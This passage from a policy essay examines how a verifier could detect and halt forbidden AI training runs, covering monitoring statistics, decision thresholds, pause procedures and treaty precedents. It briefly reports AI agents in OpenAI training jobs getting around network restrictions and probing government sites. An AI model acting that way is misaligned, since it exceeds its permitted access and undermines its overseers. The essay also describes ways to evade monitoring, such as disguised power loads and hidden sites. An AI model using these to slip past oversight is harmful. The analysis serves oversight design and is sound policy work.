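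Repeated post-training causes a different problem. A developer might pretrain a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then add 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning every month. Each round would take 2.9 days on the example cluster. A rule against single runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would never apply. If the same threshold covered all the computation behind a model, which is how the EU counts it, the model would reach it after five months. The verifier could also have plenty of warning, since the total would already be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three months.

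For this to work, the developer has to record which earlier model each version came from, and the parties have to agree on what to count. Experiments improve the developer's methods without changing the model's weights, so there is no obvious way to assign them to one model. Training data written by other models is even harder to assign. Scher and Thiergart note that generating such data could come to make up most of the cost of training, and a total that counted only weight updates would then miss most of the work. Their accounting of chip-hours avoids the problem by counting every job at a site, whichever model it serves.

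Other proposals limit processing speed, so it doesn't matter where one run ends and the next begins. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two such caps, of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents at the top speed assumed in the example. Colossus 2 already exceeds the higher cap about elevenfold. One of these proposals, *A Narrow Path*, would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, regardless of how much computation they use. This requirement suits a model under continuous development, but someone would have to test it after each significant change.

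### Chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence

When nothing at the site itself raises an alarm, the verifier has to rely on the people and purchases behind the run. Rahman rated how well several measures would work against distributed training. The ratings are one researcher's judgement:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
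| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

A chip registry depends on the parties finding nearly all existing chips at the start and tracking every new one from the factory. Location checks could help with that tracking. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. But Rahman notes that current chips lack this feature and that many could never be retrofitted with it. An evader could also combine old, unregistered chips with newer ones in the same run.

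Whistleblowing requires people who know enough to recognise a violation and can report it safely. Rahman's model is the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips, but not forbidden training runs. Such rewards mean little to an engineer at a secret government site who can't leave the country.

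Intelligence agencies could look for the hardware purchases. By Rahman's estimate, a distributed run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would take about $441 million of hardware, which a private company in a market economy could hardly buy unnoticed. A government can hide spending more easily, and either could easily disguise the $31 million needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Short-notice inspections depend on governments admitting the inspectors, as the United States and Russia did when they inspected each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Finding one site could expose the rest, but with newer training methods the run can continue without that site, so inspectors would have to visit the suspected sites at the same time.

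### Which runs would still give warning?

In-progress monitoring works best against a company that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP or above on known chips. To move such a run out of sight, the company would need either a site that satellites can probably find or thousands of small sites with thousands of potential informants. Otherwise, it would have to disguise the run as permitted work on chips that the verifier already monitors. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a private group could train without known chips, and the verifier would depend on a tip or a suspicious purchase to notice the run.

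Governments can hide larger runs. A government with 100,000 undeclared chips at 20 sites could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 38 days, if Scher and Thiergart's 30% penalty lengthened the run. No meter would record it, and an informant might come forward too late or not at all. The verifier's best chance to detect the run would have come earlier, when the 100,000 chips were missing from the registry. With only 10,000 hidden chips at one site, the same government would need most of a year, and foreign intelligence would have a reasonable chance of finding the site before the run finished.

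A training run using 32 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The verifier could still monitor registered clusters for runs of that size, but it would have almost no chance of noticing one anywhere else.

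## When is a signal strong enough to inspect or halt a run?

A large run on known chips will usually give some sign that it is under way, but the first sign is rarely conclusive. The verifier can act at once and risk disrupting honest work, or keep watching while the run gets closer to completion. It needs enough evidence to justify the action it plans, whether an inspection or a halt, and how long it must watch depends on how quickly that evidence grows.

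### Watching for longer

A five-minute power recording contains any rhythm from training, mixed with random variation. As recordings accumulate, the rhythm's contribution grows in proportion to their number, while independent random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Collecting four times as many recordings therefore doubles the strength of the rhythm relative to the random variation.

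A verifier that watches for a fixed period, such as a week, before deciding wastes days if the evidence is overwhelming after an hour. Stopping at the first suspicious recording is no better, because with a 1% false-alarm rate per recording, an honest site has a 94% chance of at least one false alarm within a day.

Sequential tests let the verifier look continuously without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an early one during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test munitions without firing more of them than necessary. It keeps a running score:

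**score = sum of ln (chance of this observation if the site is training / chance if it is honest)**

The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found still left 27% of five-minute recordings flagged, compared with 1% of honest ones. Each flagged recording therefore adds ln(0.27/0.01) = 3.3 to the score, and each unflagged one subtracts 0.3. For a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and a 5% chance of missing a real run, Wald's formulas put the upper limit at 6.9 and the lower limit at −3.0. Three flagged recordings within the first hour raise an alarm, while ten unflagged ones in a row at the start clear the site. On average, a disguised run would reach the upper limit in about 50 minutes.

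That is optimistic because it assumes the recordings are independent and all disguised runs are equally visible. Some were much harder to see in the simulations, which is probably why the researchers' own sequential test had flagged only 44% of them after an hour.

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, so an operator who has just been cleared can start training the next day. Continuing the same score doesn't help, because each honest day lowers it by about 77 points. After three honest months it would be near −7,000. A disguised run would need 36 days to bring it back up, and the 29-day run would be over by then. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a simple fix, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which never lets the score fall below zero. Past good behaviour then can't offset later evidence, so the test can detect a new run as quickly as on the first day.

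A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm at every site, so the useful measure is the average time between false alarms. Raising the alarm limit increases that time exponentially but increases the detection delay only linearly. In this example, a limit of 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 3.5 days between false alarms at one site. A limit of 15.3 keeps the average to one a month or fewer across 500 sites, and detection still takes less than two hours. Greater accuracy therefore adds little delay when the evidence accumulates steadily. In 25 of 200 simulated runs it did not, and waiting would only have used up warning time.

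Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole monitoring period, however often the verifier looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the site is training. Each recording multiplies the gambler's money by the ratio in Wald's formula, and the verifier raises an alarm if the total reaches $1,000. If the site is honest, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1,000 is at most 0.1%. This limit holds whenever the verifier stops, so an operator cannot complain that it picked a convenient moment. Kimpson and colleagues' 87% detection figure comes from a test of this kind. But the verifier has to restart the test regularly, because a long honest period shrinks the gambler's money and would delay an alarm if training began later. Each restart adds up to another 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

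### An alarm among 500 sites

Suppose a verifier monitors 500 sites where training is forbidden, and one of them hides a training run using the best known disguise. These inputs are illustrative, because the 87% figure comes from simulations and nobody knows how many operators would cheat.

With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute recording, the 2.9 false alarms per site per day add up to 1,440 across all the sites, or one a minute. A test with a rate of 0.1% per monitoring period produces about 0.5 across all the sites for the whole period. The chance that an alarm from this test is right is

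**0.87 / (0.87 + 499 × 0.001) = 64%**

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Five sites are cheating | 4.35 | 0.5 | 90% |
| There is only a 10% chance that any site is cheating | 0.087 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Five honest sites run loads that look like training | 0.87 | 5.5 | 14% |

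The last row may be closest to what a verifier would see in its first months. The simulated classifiers misclassified innocent loads with a regular cycle almost every time, and some of the 500 sites would probably have such a load. The share of correct alarms would rise once inspectors had visited those sites and learned what caused the pattern.

Governments would also argue about how likely cheating was before the alarm, since one that distrusts its rival will think it more likely. They could more easily agree on the strength of the evidence. In this example, an alarm is 870 times as likely from a cheating site as from an honest one, and each government can multiply its own initial odds of cheating by that ratio.

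A second test can strengthen a doubtful alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If it also indicates training, a 64% probability of a violation rises to 97%, and a 15% probability rises to 76%. This calculation holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A batch job that draws power in the same pattern as training may trigger both a building's meter and a sensor on the chip, so job records would be better confirmation than another power reading.

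### The decision rule

Let p be the probability of a violation, H the harm that acting would avert if the suspicion is right, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong. Acting gains H with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

**p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)**

The rule gives different thresholds for different actions. The values below are invented, apart from the $72 million, which is the cost of leaving the example cluster's 100,000 chips idle for 15 days at $2 per chip-hour:

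| Action | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Harm averted if it is right | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | $5 million | $800 million | 0.6% |
| 15-day halt at a domestic company | $72 million | $1 billion | 7% |
| 15-day halt at a rival power's site | $2 billion | $1 billion | 67% |

An inspection averts slightly less harm because it may lead to a halt too late, but very weak evidence justifies one because a mistaken inspection does so little harm. The harm from a mistake is high in the bottom row because a wrongly accused government might leave the agreement. With these numbers, a 64% alarm justifies inspecting the rival's site but falls just short of justifying a halt. A confirmed alarm at 97% justifies both.

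Even when a halt passes the test, inspecting first is usually better if there is time, because the verifier can avoid most of the harm of a mistaken halt and still stop a real violation. A very fast cluster may leave no time to inspect, and the verifier must then choose between halting on the first alarm and not halting at all.

Much of the disagreement about when to halt is about H, the harm a forbidden model would cause. Someone who expects $100 billion of harm would halt the rival's site at a probability of 2%, while someone who expects no harm would never halt it. The parties are unlikely to settle this during a crisis, so they have good reason to agree on thresholds beforehand.

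### From a question to a pause

A verifier can begin with cheap, reversible steps and move to costlier ones as the evidence grows. One possible timetable for the 29-day run, with assumed delays, looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Days | Run complete by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The evidence reaches the alarm level | 1 | 3% |
| Query | The operator says which job caused the pattern | 1 | 7% |
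| Data request | The verifier checks job records and checkpoints | 2 | 14% |
| Site visit | Inspectors count chips and put sensors on a random sample | 4 | 28% |
| Decision | The responsible body decides whether to order a pause | 5 | 45% |
| Pause | The operator saves the weights and stops the job | 3 | 55% |

By the margin formula, this leaves 29 − 16 = 13 days. The earlier illustration left nine because it allowed five days for detection.

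Querying the operator should resolve most false alarms, but it also alerts a dishonest operator that the verifier has noticed something. The agreement should therefore require the operator, once queried, to preserve its logs and checkpoints, and the verifier should already be watching for large transfers out of the building.

Stopping the job itself can be very quick. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training jobs got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and the company ended the job after 2.5 hours. In those 2.5 hours, the example cluster would complete less than 0.4% of its run. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and needed nobody's permission, whereas an international body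 would spend most of its time establishing the facts and reaching a decision.

On the million-chip cluster, the run would end during the data request. The parties could instead authorise an automatic pause and investigate afterwards. If detection took one day and the pause took effect six hours later, about 1.6 days of the run would remain. Leaving a million chips idle for the seven days of confirmation would cost $336 million, so with a 64% chance that the alarm is right, the expected waste is about $120 million per alarm. If the harm averted is again taken as $1 billion, then under the decision rule such a pause is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being right, provided that a mistake would do no great political damage.

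Delaying the use of a finished model would also help. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that improves future models, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If that research is the event to prevent, the same wait would raise a margin of −13 days on the million-chip cluster to almost one day. It would not stop someone from stealing the weights in the meantime.

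### What a pause costs and what it leaves behind

A pause is reversible because a checkpoint contains what the run needs to continue. An operator who saves a checkpoint just before stopping loses almost no work. With daily checkpoints, an abrupt stop would lose up to a day of training.

Idle chips cost the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster $4.8 million a day, so a 29-day pause would cost about as much as the run. The operator could lose less if the chips did permitted work in the meantime, or more if a competitor used the time to get ahead.

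Developers have shown that they can stop and restart. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, the second such pause in three months. Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its weight security and alignment work. But both companies chose their own timing, and a halt imposed by an outsider on an unwilling operator would be a harder test.

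The terms for restarting also matter. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's condition for resuming in September: "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI itself decided whether it was confident. In an international agreement, the pause order would need to state what the operator must show, such as a corrected declaration or a passed test, and who decides whether it is enough. If the run was forbidden from the start, the order would end it.

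Stopping a run leaves a partly trained model. A run that stops on day 16 is 55% complete, and anyone with the checkpoint could finish it in 13 days on another 100,000 chips, or in about 31 hours on a million. A 10-terabyte checkpoint takes just over two hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, so before or during the pause the verifier would have to fingerprint every saved copy, block transfers out of the site, and lock the files. The operator and the verifier could each hold half of the encryption key, so that neither could open the files alone. Inspectors could check that a listed copy was sealed or erased, but could not prove that nobody had made another one earlier.

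Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give a high readiness rating to data centre inspections and to data centre controls such as switches that shut down the chips. They give the security of model weights only a medium rating, meaning it still needs significant work, so stopping the chips appears easier than containing the weights they have already produced.

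### Who could order a halt?

MIRI's draft treaty gives the clearest answer, though no government has adopted it. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the treaty's agency can order one run or a whole class of runs paused until it considers them safe. A country that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and only the agency can approve a restart.

Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model on the EU market, require its developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act doesn't expressly let the Commission stop a training run, and it may not cover a model that stays in-house.

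No American federal law appears to give an agency express power to stop a run. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this. A president might try to use emergency powers, but the company would probably challenge the order in court.

Anthropic's proposals for a government power to block dangerous AI models changed considerably during 2026. In June the company wanted the government to be able to block their deployment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to make testing mandatory. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it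 threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the danger had to be imminent.

An imminence test suits a finished model but would make it nearly impossible to halt a training run, because the verifier would have to show that a model that doesn't exist yet is about to kill people. A halt based on a power reading or a false declaration needs to be legally triggered by the violation itself.

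Amodei's November proposal comes much closer to this. According to Stanton, the Anthropic chief wants the government to be able to block internal training, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the result "close to a license to train" and notes that OpenAI's proposal of the same day names no enforcer. Amodei does not want a general halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

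No such power exists between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). A government could use the channel to send the first query in the timetable, but nothing in the reports suggests that either side has to answer, admit inspectors or stop a run.

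### Three inspections or seven?

Negotiators faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismometers, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In August 1960 it suggested 20 inspections, and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

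According to the Arms Control Association, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again after the Cuban missile crisis, in a letter of 19 December 1962, but no more than two or three. The United States came down to seven in February 1963. Two months later, the American and British ambassadors offered a total believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time. The offer did not end the deadlock. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so it did not need on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

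*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on this episode for AI. It argues that three and seven each reflected how a government weighed uncertainty against intrusion, rather than a technical calculation. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* supports this reading, since it records disagreement over the number even within the Kennedy administration.

A better statistical test can make a small quota of visits more useful. If the verifier of the 500 sites restarts its test every month, it can expect about six false alarms a year. A quota of seven visits would cover those and one real violation, while a quota of three would leave four of the seven alarms unexamined. With the cruder test, which gives a false alarm every minute, the verifier would use up seven visits in seven minutes. Even with the better test, a cheating government could use up the quota by staging harmless but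 suspicious loads at other sites.

Later treaties allowed inspections on demand, with mixed results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state can limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets (managed access). No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a diplomatic quarrel, retaliation, or an embarrassing failure to find anything.

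The convention's deadlines would also be too slow for AI. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can take up to 108 more hours to let the team into the site, five days in all. In that time, the million-chip cluster could start and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 100,000-chip cluster could complete 17% of the run.

A state can also refuse an inspection. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was itself a warning, but it did not give the inspectors access. An AI agreement could treat refusal as grounds for the next step, so that an operator could not gain time by keeping inspectors out.

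### False halts, leaked secrets and hesitation

Companies have good reason to fear wrongful halts. A mistaken 15-day pause would cost the example operator $72 million, and a competitor or hostile government might try to provoke one. The verifier can reduce this risk by confirming alarms with a different kind of evidence and letting the chips do permitted work during a pause. The parties could also set up a compensation fund. If false alarms averaged one every two months, and each caused a 15-day halt at a site with 100,000 chips, the fund would pay out about $430 million a year. This is an upper estimate, since most false alarms should end with a query or a visit. Compensation would not restore a lost lead over a competitor, so companies would probably still object.

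Inspections can also expose secrets. Daley points out that the access that reassures one side can reveal the other's weaknesses. Better AI increases this risk, because the analysis that helps inspectors find violations also helps them infer things they were not supposed to learn. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) reply that the secrets are already leaking through departing employees, published research, spies and cyberattacks. They propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with physical access and permission to read job logs, code and internal messages.

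Permanent inspectors would also save time. If they cut confirmation from seven days to one, the margin on the 29-day run would rise from 13 days to 19. But the argument about leaks weakens as security improves. Amodei wants American companies to guard their weights and algorithms more closely against China. A government that followed this advice would have more to lose from admitting Chinese inspectors, and the country in the lead would have the most to lose.

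Less intrusive methods may eventually ease the conflict. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses proofs and monitoring built into the infrastructure alongside direct oversight, and says that the methods vary in maturity. For now, managed access is the more realistic compromise. Inspectors could check a list of jobs and the current drawn by a sample of chips without reading the training code.

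A government may also hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous, even if the decision rule favours acting. Accusing a rival does immediate political harm, while the harm from waiting may never occur. Daley's proposed agreement would define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. The history of challenge inspections suggests that this may not be enough if a government still has to make the accusation. An alarm from an agreed instrument could trigger the first steps automatically, and officials would then have to decide whether to stop a process already under way.

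Governments may refuse to let an instrument shut down their most valuable computers. They might more readily accept an automatic pause that ends after three days unless the responsible body extends it. Each false alarm would then cost the operator of 100,000 chips $14.4 million, and six a year would cost $86 million even if they all happened at sites of that size. But under the timetable above, three days would cover only the query and the data request. Inspectors would have to reach the site much faster, or the body would have to extend the pause before it had their findings.
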